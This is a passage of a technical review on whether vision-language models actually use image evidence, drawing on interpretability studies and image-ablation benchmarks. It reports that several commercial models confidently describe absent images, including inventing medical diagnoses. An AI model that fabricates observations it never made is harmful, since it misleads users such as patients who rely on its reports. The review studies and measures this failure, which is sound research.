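A language model can also answer many visual questions without a picture, so Tsimpoukelli and colleagues compared Frozen with a blind version of it. They trained the blind version the same way but on black images, so its encoder could learn only a fixed pair of vectors that suited captions in general. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, Frozen was right 29.5% of the time and the blind version 26.2% with no worked examples in the prompt. With four examples, they scored 38.2% and 33.3%. The pictures therefore added three to five percentage points, and the rest came from the language model and the training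 on captions. When the researchers let the language model's weights change as well, accuracy without examples fell to 24.0%, below the blind version.

The best-known example from Frozen is a picture of an airplane with the question "who invented this?", which the system answered with the Wright brothers. Frozen was trained on Conceptual Captions, which replaces names with general words such as "person", so the system could have learned about the Wright brothers only from text. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues explain that the encoder identified the airplane and the language model retrieved who invented it. This is the right way to answer the question, but it uses the picture as a cue, since details such as the number of engines make no difference once the airplane is identified.

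Frozen was also tested on nonsense words, such as "dax" and "blicket", that had no associations. The prompt showed pictures from two categories, labelled with these words, and then a new picture to name. With five pictures per category, Frozen was right 58.9% of the time, against 45.3% for a blind baseline and 50% for picking one of the two words at random. With five categories, it did no better than chance. In a harder task, the new words appeared in a question about another picture. Frozen answered correctly 7.9% of the time, against 0.4% for a blind model.

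No language prior links "dax" to a picture of a dog, so the system must use information from the pictures to choose "dax". That information need not be very detailed, because the captions had taught the encoder about dogs and the system could solve the task by treating "dax" as another word for "dog".

### A single linear map

Frozen's image encoder could adapt to the language model. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) prevented this by freezing both an existing image encoder and the language model, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. They trained only a linear map from the encoder to the language model. Each number the map outputs is a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers.

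A linear map can rotate, stretch and combine directions, but it cannot identify a squirrel from raw pixels. So if the language model describes the squirrel, the encoder must already represent it in a form the language model can use after a linear map.

The choice of encoder was the main control. CLIP was trained on pictures with full captions, so any similarity to a language model might come from the captions. NF-ResNet-50 was trained to sort pictures into named classes, and BEIT was trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, without any language. As a baseline, Merullo and colleagues gave the NF-ResNet-50 architecture random weights, so that it had no learned visual features, and then trained the map as usual. If the map simply produced plausible captions regardless of the picture, this version would have done well too.

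The table shows some of the results. The caption score, CIDEr-D, is higher when a caption shares more informative words with captions written by people. In the animal test, the system described pictures of 50 kinds of animals, and a caption counted as correct if it contained the animal's name.

| Encoder | Language in its training | Caption score (COCO photographs) | Animal named correctly | Question answering, no examples | Question answering, four examples |
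|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Full captions | 54.9 | 59% | 33.3% | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | Class names | 36.2 | 43% | 27.6% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | None | 22.3 | 13% | 24.9% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | None | 4.8 | 0.4% | 25.3% | 37.4% |
| No image | – | – | – | 20.6% | 37.0% |

The captions depended on what the encoder had learned. With random weights the score was close to zero, while CLIP did better than a comparable system in which the researchers had also trained the encoder and small added modules in the language model. Language in the encoder's training helped a great deal. When BEIT received further training on named classes, its score rose from 22.3 to 51.0, so its architecture did not explain the lower score. The experiment didn't control for the number of vectors per picture, which was 144 for CLIP, 196 for BEIT and only two for NF-ResNet-50.

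The question-answering results are weaker. With four examples in the prompt, images encoded by CLIP raised accuracy about three points above what the language model achieved with no image, while images encoded by BEIT lowered it by five. Without examples, the language model scored 20.6% on its own and 25.3% with an encoder that had random weights. Vectors from such an encoder can't contain much useful information about the picture, so part of the gain probably came from having trained vectors in the prompt at all, as in Frozen's blind version. CLIP scored 33.3%, and it is fairer to attribute to its features the eight points above the random encoder than the whole difference from 20.6%.

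The system with BEIT scored low, but when it named the wrong animal, it chose one about as closely related to the right animal as the systems with CLIP or NF-ResNet-50 did when they were wrong. The average closeness was about 0.8 for all three, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on a hierarchy of word meanings. The system might call a squirrel a rabbit, for example, but not a whale. Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEIT passes on coarse visual properties, such as being small and furry, without the category that a word would name. If so, the visual vectors do more than pick out the name of an object.

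Merullo and colleagues also describe how the language model can make the pictures look more informative than they are. If it recognizes a beach, it may add "building a sandcastle" because that often follows in text, and the caption then appears to show that the system detected a sandcastle. They call this runoff and consider the problem limited, partly because their results held up across several large datasets, but they acknowledge that nobody can measure its full extent.

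### Neurons that convert image features into words

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, investigated where such a system converts images into language. They too combined a frozen text model with an image encoder trained without human labels, and trained only a linear map between them. The map's output vectors could not be read directly as words describing the picture, so the language model must do some of the translation in its later layers.

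To find out how, Schwettmann and colleagues examined single neurons, the units that make up the feed-forward networks in each layer. They estimated how much a neuron contributed to a word of the caption with a linear approximation, in effect multiplying the neuron's activity by the rate at which the word's score changes with that activity. They then used the matrix with which the model scores its vocabulary to find which words the neuron's output makes more likely. They called a neuron multimodal if it converted image content into related text.

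*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), a later study of such neurons, summarizes the findings. The multimodal neurons were in the deeper layers, responded systematically to particular visual concepts and had a causal effect on captions, meaning that changing a neuron's activity changes the caption. The causal effect matters because a neuron could be active whenever a horse is in the picture without contributing to the word "horse".

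The weights of these neurons were learned from text, before the language model was given any pictures. A neuron that promotes words about horses presumably had a similar role in text already, and the picture activates it. This is good evidence that visual activations reach concepts the model learned from text. The causal test doesn't show whether they also carry any other information from the picture. A neuron for horses could affect every caption about a horse without responding to how many legs the horse has.

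### Reading visual tokens as words

The simplest way to look for words in a visual token is the logit lens, which Neo and colleagues, among others, have used on LLaVA. The logit lens takes the unembedding matrix W, with which a VLM scores its vocabulary at the last token, and applies it to a state h at any position and any layer:

scores = hW

The highest-scoring words serve as a description of h. For example, if a patch of a church tower gives "tower" and "clock", h appears to contain that information in a form close to words.

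The logit lens can miss information in the early layers. The matrix W fits states that are ready to become the next word, and states in the first half of the network usually aren't, so the logit lens may produce nonsense for a visual token that contains a lot of information. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, point out that the logit lens also describes every state with single vocabulary items, many of which are only fragments of words.

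Their alternative, LatentLens, compares visual tokens with the states that words have in the middle of a sentence. It works in four steps:

1. Run about three million short descriptions of parts of pictures through the language model.
2. Store the state of each word at eight different layers, with at most 20 examples per vocabulary item and layer.
3. Take the state of a visual token and find the five stored states that point in the most similar direction.
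4. Use the words that belong to those five states, together with their sentences, as the description.

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A patch showing part of a clock tower might match the word "clocks" in a description of a stone tower, even if the patch resembles no entry in the vocabulary.

Krojer and colleagues compared the methods on six existing VLMs and nine that they built by pairing each of three language models with each of three image encoders. For each pair, they trained only a small network connecting the two. GPT-5 then compared the five words with the patch and counted the token as interpretable if at least one word described something visible in the patch, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the image. GPT-5 agreed with the researchers' own annotations in 84.4% of 1,020 cases.

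On average, LatentLens made 68% of the visual tokens interpretable, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a comparison with the model's input vocabulary. The gap between LatentLens and the logit lens was wider for LLaMA3 with the SigLIP encoder (62.3% versus 7.1%). Among existing VLMs, LatentLens reached 86% for Molmo-7B-D but only 33–35% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

The larger collection of descriptions explains little of this gap. With a random 0.1% of the stored states, LatentLens still found 58% of the tokens interpretable in three of the combinations. Adding a learned correction for each layer to the logit lens didn't close the gap, and it made the results worse in three of the four combinations tested. The kind of state used in the comparison seems to matter most. In a picture that contains printed words, LatentLens returned "couch" for the patch with "couch",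 while the logit lens returned "potato", a sensible next word but not what the patch shows.

However, the standard for "interpretable" is lenient. When Krojer and colleagues trained the connecting network to answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was, instead of writing captions, the share of interpretable tokens dropped from 72% to about 38%, and what remained were a few generic words such as "upper" and "background". GPT-5 can evidently accept vague matches for many patches. But after only 100 steps of caption training the share was about 12%, so LatentLens doesn't find suitable words for just any vector.

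The drop in the top-or-bottom experiment also shows that the resemblance to words comes from the connecting network learning to write captions, not just from its connection to a language model.

Visual tokens can be interpretable without leading to good captions. With LLaMA3, tokens from DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, were interpretable more often than tokens from SigLIP (77% against 62%). But captions from models with DINOv2 averaged 4.4 out of 10, while those from models with SigLIP or CLIP averaged 6.8. Krojer and colleagues say they haven't studied whether the words they find affect a VLM's answers, so LatentLens has the same limit as a probe.

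In *Beyond Intermediate States*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how the model uses a visual token. They gave the language model in LLaVA-NeXT a single visual token and asked it to describe the picture. For patches that showed a carrot, it answered "Carrot" with a probability of about 80%. Across 6,400 patches, the probability of the most likely word averaged only about 24%, so carrots are a favorable case. Removing one token from a complete picture hardly changed the output, probably because neighboring tokens contain much of the same information.

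### Where in the network visual and text features meet

Studies disagree about the layer at which any resemblance between visual tokens and text begins. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, again through a linear map. The combined model scored similarly on several benchmarks to the first LLaVA model, whose language model was not kept frozen.

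They analyzed the visual tokens with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Other researchers had already trained one for each layer of Gemma-2 on text, and each feature came with a description of the text that activates it. Because the language model was frozen, these dictionaries still fitted it exactly. If visual tokens use the same features as text, the autoencoder should reproduce them accurately from a few features. Venhoff and colleagues measured the error at each layer as

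error = average of ‖v − v̂‖²

where v is the state of a visual token and v̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction. They also counted the active features and had GPT-4o judge whether the descriptions of the three strongest features matched something in the picture.

All three measures settled around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the reconstructions were poor and the descriptions rarely matched. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual information becomes fully expressed in language features only in the middle-to-late layers, and that the encoder's output is a bad fit for the early layers.

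Krojer and colleagues, by contrast, found interpretable visual tokens at the input of the language model. Visual tokens there mostly resembled the states that text has around layers 8 to 16, rather than the states of text at the input. They called this the mid-layer leap. Text tokens change quickly in the first few layers as they take in their context, while visual tokens change much less, perhaps because the encoder has already combined information from across the picture. This may partly explain the disagreement, because an autoencoder trained only on text at layer 2 would miss the resemblance to text at later layers.

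The length of the vectors could add to the problem. In the nine combinations that Krojer and colleagues trained, visual tokens were often 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens. If a vector and its reconstruction both become ten times as long, the error in the formula above becomes 100 times as large, but the cosine between them stays the same. It is unclear whether Venhoff and colleagues' visual tokens were unusually long, and length alone wouldn't explain why the feature descriptions didn't match. The mid-layer leap doesn't explain everything either, because layer 18 of 26 is proportionally deeper in the model than layers 8 to 16 of about 30.

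Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, found early alignment with a different method. They took the representation of a text concept such as "Jupiter" at some layer of Gemma 3, then adjusted the pixels of an image until its representation at that layer pointed in the same direction. At layer 1, more than half of the resulting images showed recognizable features of the animals, activities or seasons they had started from. This method compares text and image at the same layer, so the result doesn't depend on matching an image to a later layer. But the method searches for the image that fits best, and an ordinary photograph may match the concept much less closely. Venhoff and colleagues also studied a different model. The evidence supports some early alignment, and the amount a study finds depends on how it compares text and images.

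### Familiar concepts and new information

One could read all this as support for the cue hypothesis. A frozen language model's knowledge of airplanes and beaches comes only from text, and visual vectors would make that knowledge useful by selecting concepts from it. The examples of the Wright brothers and the imagined sandcastle fit this reading, as do the neurons that existed before the model received any images.

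But a shared format can also carry new information. The text prompt "This ostrich has three legs" uses only familiar words, each of which selects a concept the model already has, but the combination is new and contradicts the language prior. Visual tokens could work the same way. If they select "ostrich" in one place and "leg" in three others, they contain evidence for three legs, even though each token resembles an ordinary word.

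Some results point this way. When a picture contains printed words, LatentLens finds them at the right patches, and the rest of the scene doesn't determine what those words are. BEIT's vectors conveyed that an animal was small and furry, but not its name. Visual tokens could also carry more than the nearest word. At layer 16 in two of the combinations that used CLIP, many tokens had a cosine of about 0.35–0.4 with their closest text state. Even at 0.4, the component along the text state accounts for only 0.4² = 16% of the vector's squared length. The other 84% might hold detail that no single word expresses, or might be of no use to the language model.

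I expect the answer to depend on the detail in question, because these systems learned mostly from captions. A caption usually names the animal and may mention its color, but hardly anyone writes that an ostrich has two legs. Training on captions therefore rewards the connecting network much more for passing on "ostrich" than for passing on the number of legs.

LatentLens could test this directly by comparing the words it finds at the legs of a three-legged ostrich with those at the legs of an ordinary one.

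## Answers given without the image or with a blurred one

LatentLens may find the word "clocks" in a visual token, but this doesn't show that the model's answer depends on that token. A more direct test is to remove the image, or blur the part the question is about, and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need that visual detail to produce it. The model may still use the detail when it is available, but several studies in this area conclude too quickly from an unchanged answer that the model ignores its images.

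### Describing images that don't exist

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent commercial VLMs 200 questions about images without attaching any image. The questions, called Phantom-0, cover 20 categories, from chest X-rays to newspapers and satellite views. One asks, "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" A sensible reply would be that there is no X-ray. But the models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, a behavior Asadi and colleagues call a mirage.

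The answers were often very detailed. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas license plate and reported 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the features a textbook would list. A detailed description is therefore poor evidence that a model used an image.

GPT-5 also judged the responses in this experiment, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate depended a lot on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat interfaces than through the API, but most of this difference disappeared when the researchers added a line stating that the message had one attachment.

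In a test of medical mirages, or descriptions of images that were never provided, Gemini-3-Pro had to describe and diagnose a nonexistent medical image 200 times for each of five kinds of image. It diagnosed disease more often than it reported normal findings, and its diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's upload fails without warning, such a model could return an alarming diagnosis without having received an image.

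The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. These are older than the models of mid-2026, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

### Accuracy without the image

Mirages can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues removed the images or video frames from six benchmarks, left the prompts unchanged and tested four models: GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They then calculated

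mirage score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image

The models' average scores were 70–80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

Like the perceptual score, the mirage score doesn't account for guessing. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time without the image and 70% with it. Its mirage score is 50/70 = 71%. But if every question has four options, guessing alone gives 25%, and the share of the model's real success that survives without the image is

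(50 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 56%

The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions, the only kind used from the medical benchmark VQA-RAD. If a model is 70% accurate with the image, guessing at random without it would give a mirage score of 71%. Asadi and colleagues suggest that medical benchmarks have high mirage scores because expert questions are hard to write and because medicine relies heavily on population statistics. Guessing probably explains some of the high scores too.

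The paper gives enough detail to make the correction for three of the benchmarks. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1 in percent.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Mirage score | Accuracy from guessing | Score after subtracting guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 25 | 45 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 20 | 52 |
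| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 20 | 57 |

About half of the model's accuracy above chance remains after the correction, which is still a lot. This is especially striking for MMMU-Pro, which already excluded questions that text-only models could solve.

Asadi and colleagues also claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Their own counts for Gemini-3-Pro don't quite fit this. On MedXpertQA-MM, it answered 37.9% of the questions correctly without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points. On MicroVQA, images added 36.7 points to an accuracy of 32.1%. The counts may come from a separate run, but they suggest that the claim doesn't hold in every case.

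### Why this doesn't show that models ignore images

A model that can say without a picture that a chicken has two legs may still count the legs when given a picture. We can't determine from its accuracy without the picture whether it does.

The same is true of average accuracy. A model that scores 50% without the image and 70% with it might answer half the questions from the text and use the image only for another fifth, or it might use the image for every question and misread it 30% of the time. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they are not claiming that models never use images.

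One part of the study by Asadi and colleagues gives good evidence that models do use images. Their B-Clean filter keeps a question only if every model in the comparison got it wrong without the image. They applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, which left 428 questions from MMMU-Pro. With the images, GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% of these correctly and Gemini-3-Pro answered 72.8%. A model that ignored the images would mostly have repeated its wrong answers. Some answers would have changed by chance, because the models choose their words partly at random, but this could hardly have made two-thirds of them correct.

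MicroVQA gave the opposite result. GPT-5.1 answered only 15.4% of the 240 remaining questions correctly, which is worse than guessing among five options. The model may have often given the same answer it would give from the text alone, since the filter had selected questions on which that answer was wrong. Alternatively, it may have misread the microscope images.

B-Clean removed 74–77% of each benchmark. Even if the text contained no clues, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of questions with five options, and on 58% of questions with four. Many of the questions the filter removed may therefore be good visual questions that one of the models guessed correctly.

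### Clues in the wording

To test how much a benchmark's text can reveal, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters and no image encoder, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the frontier VLMs, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The small language model was trained on 100,000 examples of how this benchmark's questions and answers go together, which the radiologists had not seen, so its score doesn't mean it is better at radiology than they are. The questions contain enough clues to produce a top score without the image, so a top score on this test isn't evidence that a model used the image. The result doesn't show that the frontier VLMs relied on the same clues.

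Another experiment suggests that models use such clues less when they are told to guess. GPT-5.1 answered the questions from MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro again, this time with a prompt stating that the image was missing and asking for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. The model did better without this prompt in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subject categories, worse in five and equally well in two.

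Asadi and colleagues infer that when the model assumes there is an image, it uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when it reasons openly about the most likely option. They may be right, but the new prompt also asked the model to write down the reason for its choice, and they tested only one model. Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need an image. The evidence is stronger that this method will miss some of those questions.

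### Looking for mirages when the image is present

A model that can answer as though it had an image might also ignore what an image shows when it is given one. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in the internal states of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

They could not observe such a mirage directly, so they compared each model's responses to a question with and without the image. If the answers were the same and the wording was similar, they labelled the response given with the image "mirage-like". If, without the image, the model expressed uncertainty or declined to answer, they labelled the response given with the image "non-mirage-like". They left out the remaining cases.

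The two groups might have contained different kinds of questions, so the researchers also built matched pairs. They had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for questions where one phrasing led to a mirage-like response and another didn't. Both phrasings in a pair had the same meaning and went with the same image.

With these pairs, a linear probe on the models' main internal states predicted the label with 65–75% accuracy for Ovis and 57–72% for Qwen, depending on the benchmark. Guessing would give 50%. As a check, Ben-Levi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the text of the responses, which reached 58–67% for Ovis and 45–59% for Qwen. The probe did better every time, but sometimes only slightly, as with Ovis on MedXpertQA (68.0% against 66.7%).

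A probe that used the difference between the model's states with and without the image reached 97% on VQA-RAD. This result is less impressive than it looks because the label depends on what the model wrote without the image, so the probe may mainly have detected whether the model declined to answer.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two mechanisms for mirages. With textual bias, the model answers from the wording of the question and doesn't use visual representations. With a spurious image, it forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answers from that. If they are right, removing clues from the text would help only with textual bias.

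Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions are short and usually need the image. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like responses depended on the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much a question's text helps the model find the correct answer a*:

PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?")

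For Ovis, this Prior Harnessing Index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The wording of the VQA-RAD questions made the correct answer less likely, so Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that the model must have based its answers on an imagined picture instead.

However, a model can also answer "yes" to a question about pneumonia without forming an internal image. A low PHI rules out one source of correct answers, but it doesn't show that the model has formed a spurious image. Training the probes separately on questions that need the image and questions that don't should have made the two mechanisms easier to tell apart, but it didn't improve the probes' accuracy.

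A bigger problem is that a model that examines an X-ray carefully and finds no pneumonia is labelled "mirage-like" if it would have written much the same without the X-ray. The probes may therefore detect which phrasings lead a model to answer as if it had seen an image, regardless of how it uses an image it does have. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their labels as a proxy and the two mechanisms as a hypothesis. They didn't run a causal test, which would require changing the model's internal states to see whether its answers changed.

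### Replacing the image with a caption

Giving the model a short description instead of a picture tests how much visual detail a question needs. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, did this with eight open VLMs and nine benchmarks. One model, InternVL3-14B, wrote all the captions. They measured the loss as

caption substitution = (accuracy with image − accuracy with caption) / accuracy with image

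A value near zero means the caption is about as good as the image, and a negative value means the caption is better. The caption did at least as well as the image in roughly a third of the model-benchmark pairs.

On CountBench, which asks how many objects a photograph shows, average accuracy was 78.6% with the image and 9.5% with neither image nor caption. Giving the models a caption instead of the image recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, so they needed visual information, but a caption could supply it. On MMMU, accuracy was 46.5% with the image and 42.7% with neither, so the image added little that a caption could replace.

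A caption can contain evidence as well as a cue, so the test only shows whether a question needs more detail than one model's caption included. In one example from CLEVR, a benchmark of simple geometric scenes, the caption described a partly hidden yellow cube as "cylindrical or rounded". The VLM correctly answered "cube" when given the image, but answered "cylinder" when given the caption instead.

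Results varied more between model families than between model sizes. The two larger Qwen3-VL models lost 28–29% of their accuracy on average when they received captions instead of images, while InternVL3.5-1B and InternVL3.5-30B did better with captions. Fu and colleagues suspect that the InternVL3.5 models recall answers from their text training and that the images interfere. A simpler explanation for the one-billion-parameter model is that the captions came from a model 14 times its size, which may have been better at interpreting the images.

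### Blurring the part that matters

Removing the whole image is a crude test, since a model might respond to the general scene and still miss the detail in question. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the region that the question was about. For "Is there a spoon in the image?", one program picks out the word "spoon", another looks for a spoon in the picture, and a third traces its outline. The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the blur:

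VSI = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / p′(w)]

Here p(w) is the probability that the next word is w given the original picture, and p′(w) is the same probability given the blurred one. A VSI of zero means that blurring the picture did not change the next-word probabilities.

Zhang tested six open VLMs on three benchmarks and counted a sample as insensitive if its VSI was below 0.05. Between 40% and 97% of samples were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark. In a test of one model on 200 samples, 41.5% were insensitive when Zhang blurred part of the image, but only 6% were when Zhang blurred all of it, so that model clearly responded to its images in general.

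An insensitive model in this sense may still have reacted to the blur. Suppose the probability of "yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and that of "no" rises from 0.10 to 0.20. With natural logarithms,

VSI = 0.90 × log(0.90/0.80) + 0.10 × log(0.10/0.20) ≈ 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037

The model's probability of "no" has doubled, but the sample still counts as insensitive. Zhang reports that the main patterns don't depend on the exact threshold, which supports the comparisons but doesn't change what the percentages mean.

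An answer may also stay the same for good reasons. A blurred object may still be recognizable from its remaining color and rough shape, or from its surroundings. And one of the benchmarks, POPE, includes questions about absent objects as well as present ones. If the image has no spoon, the program can only select something else to blur, which shouldn't change the answer "no".

Different models tended to be insensitive to the same samples. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.40 across the three benchmarks, and 0.55 on POPE. Zhang concludes that insensitivity is largely a property of the sample and suspects that it results from the way image encoders learn from captions. But absent objects and surroundings that give away the answer would also affect every model alike.

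To test whether the encoder loses the visual information, Zhang trained probes to tell blurred images from clean ones. The probes used each model's own encoder and 83 samples on which Qwen3-VL-8B had a low VSI. They were right 72–79% of the time, but the blur changed the models' top answer on only 2–11% of the same samples. The difference was at least 65 percentage points for every model, and Zhang concludes from this that the encoder detects the change but the signal doesn't reach the output.

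Comparing probe accuracy with the rate of changed answers has two problems. First, a probe that has learned nothing is right 50% of the time, while a model that never changes its answer scores 0%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap is 0.734 − 0.024 = 0.71, but a probe at chance would still have given a gap of 0.50 − 0.024 = 0.476. Second, the samples were ones where this model's predictions had hardly moved, so few answers were likely to change.

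More importantly, a probe can detect that part of a picture is blurred without containing any information about whether there is a spoon in it. A model that answers "yes" to both versions may have detected the blur and correctly ignored it. To show that the language model disregards evidence, Zhang would need a probe that recovers the correct answer from the encoder on samples that the VLM gets wrong.

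Most of the insensitive answers were correct. When Zhang ranked Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on POPE by VSI, the least sensitive fifth had an error rate of 10.5%, compared with zero for the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, a benchmark of pictures that image encoders tend to confuse, the least sensitive fifth had fewer errors (15% against 25%). VSI was most useful for science questions in the MMStar benchmark, where a low VSI, measured by blurring the whole image, predicted Qwen2.5-VL-32B's errors quite well, though there were only 46 of those questions.

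The clearest failures occur when a model answers with high confidence that a visible object is absent, and blurring the object doesn't affect its answer. Zhang found 11 samples that three models all got wrong with high confidence and that were among the least sensitive to blurring for each model. The models seem to have answered these regardless of the evidence, but these samples are a tiny part of the 40–97%.

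### Missing and swapped medical images

*Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* tested eight models on 233 image-based questions from the Japanese board examination in diagnostic radiology. The best model, o3, scored 72% with the images and 67% without them. The images significantly improved accuracy for only two of the eight models.

Substituting a different patient's image is a harder test than removing the image, because the model can't detect that an image is missing. The perceptual score also relies on shuffled images, but tracking each question separately provides more information. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (Wang, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 2,000 medical questions with the correct image, no image and another question's image. Accuracy was 51.7%, 36.5% and 31.3%, respectively. The model answered only 17.6% of the questions correctly with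 the right image and incorrectly in both other conditions, while it answered 17.0% correctly in all three.

Wang then trained the language model on 10,000 questions of the same kind. Accuracy with the correct image rose by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. The share of questions answered correctly in all three conditions rose from 17.0% to 20.2%, and the model changed its answer less often when the image changed. Training on image questions had therefore made the answers less dependent on the images. Overall accuracy does not show this effect, and neither does the comparison with no image, where the correct image helped slightly more after training than before.

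In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) chose the replacement images more carefully. Their audit covers eight systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of which ask whether a chest radiograph shows a particular finding, such as pneumonia. One swap uses a radiograph from another patient with the same status for that finding, so the correct answer stays the same. The other uses a radiograph from a patient with the opposite status, so the answer should change. A model that uses the image as evidence should change its answer much more often after the second swap.

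The researchers also used a black rectangle to cover either the region of the radiograph that radiologists had marked as showing the finding or an equally large region elsewhere, usually its mirror image on the other side of the chest. The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that changed. RAD-DINO is a classifier that uses only image features, not the question.

| System | Swap, same status | Swap, opposite status | Marked region hidden | Other region hidden |
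|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| RAD-DINO | 17.7 | 59.5 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | too few cases | too few cases |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM, answered "yes" to every question. When given a new image, Mistral-Small-4 changed its answer about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed, so it wasn't using the finding as evidence. Counting only changed answers would not have revealed this. The other three VLMs and RAD-DINO used the image. The remaining two systems were language models that received only the question.

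One of these text-only models, MedGemma-27B-text, scored 55.3% over all the questions, higher than both LLaVA-Med and Mistral-Small-4. On a subset in which every finding was present, it scored 91.8%, mainly because it nearly always answered "yes". Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also compared the systems on 1,976 questions that need the image, averaging each system's accuracy on "yes" cases with its accuracy on "no" cases. Gemma-4 reached 63.4%, a modest advantage over the text-only model's 53.0%. In a separate comparison on 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

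The three VLMs that used the image kept about half of their correct answers when the new patient had the opposite status. RAD-DINO, which takes no text input, kept 40% of its correct answers. Some of the unchanged answers must therefore come from misreading the radiographs, which are hard even for specialists, rather than from the language prior.

The audit again shows that results depend heavily on how the experimenter removes the image. Without any image, Gemma-4 declined to answer every question about a finding, which Asadi and colleagues wanted models to do but rarely saw. Qwen3-VL did answer, and 64% of its originally correct answers stayed the same. But when the researchers replaced the image with random noise or a photograph of a cat, all three VLMs answered "no" whenever they answered. Accuracy in these conditions mostly reflects how a model responds when something is obviously wrong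 with its input.

RAD-DINO, a classifier that depends entirely on the image, had the highest accuracy of the eight on questions about findings. Surprisingly, hiding the region that radiologists had marked changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. Some findings had a second marked region that stayed visible, but even when there was only one region, hiding it changed only 7.4%. The rest of the radiograph evidently contains enough related signs to support the same answer. For an enlarged heart, hiding the region changed 1% of the answers, perhaps because the size of the black rectangle reveals the size of the heart.

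If an image-only system can be this insensitive to losing the relevant region, the same insensitivity in a VLM can't show that the VLM ignores the image. This applies to Zhang's blurred regions and to a method in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which disrupts the image region that each phrase of a written report describes and has the model regenerate the report. A phrase that changes depends on the image in some way, but an unchanged phrase may come from the language prior or from evidence elsewhere in the image.

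## Images that contradict what the model expects

Researchers can edit an image, rather than hide part of it, so that the correct answer changes. The result is a counterfactual image, such as a photograph of a puma with five legs.

Images that contradict what the model expects separate evidence from cues more sharply than any other behavioral test, because the question stays the same and the language prior predicts a particular mistake. A model that says a five-legged puma has four legs has probably recalled the usual number, while one that says six seems to have miscounted. Many studies therefore report both accuracy and a bias rate, the share of answers that match the usual fact.

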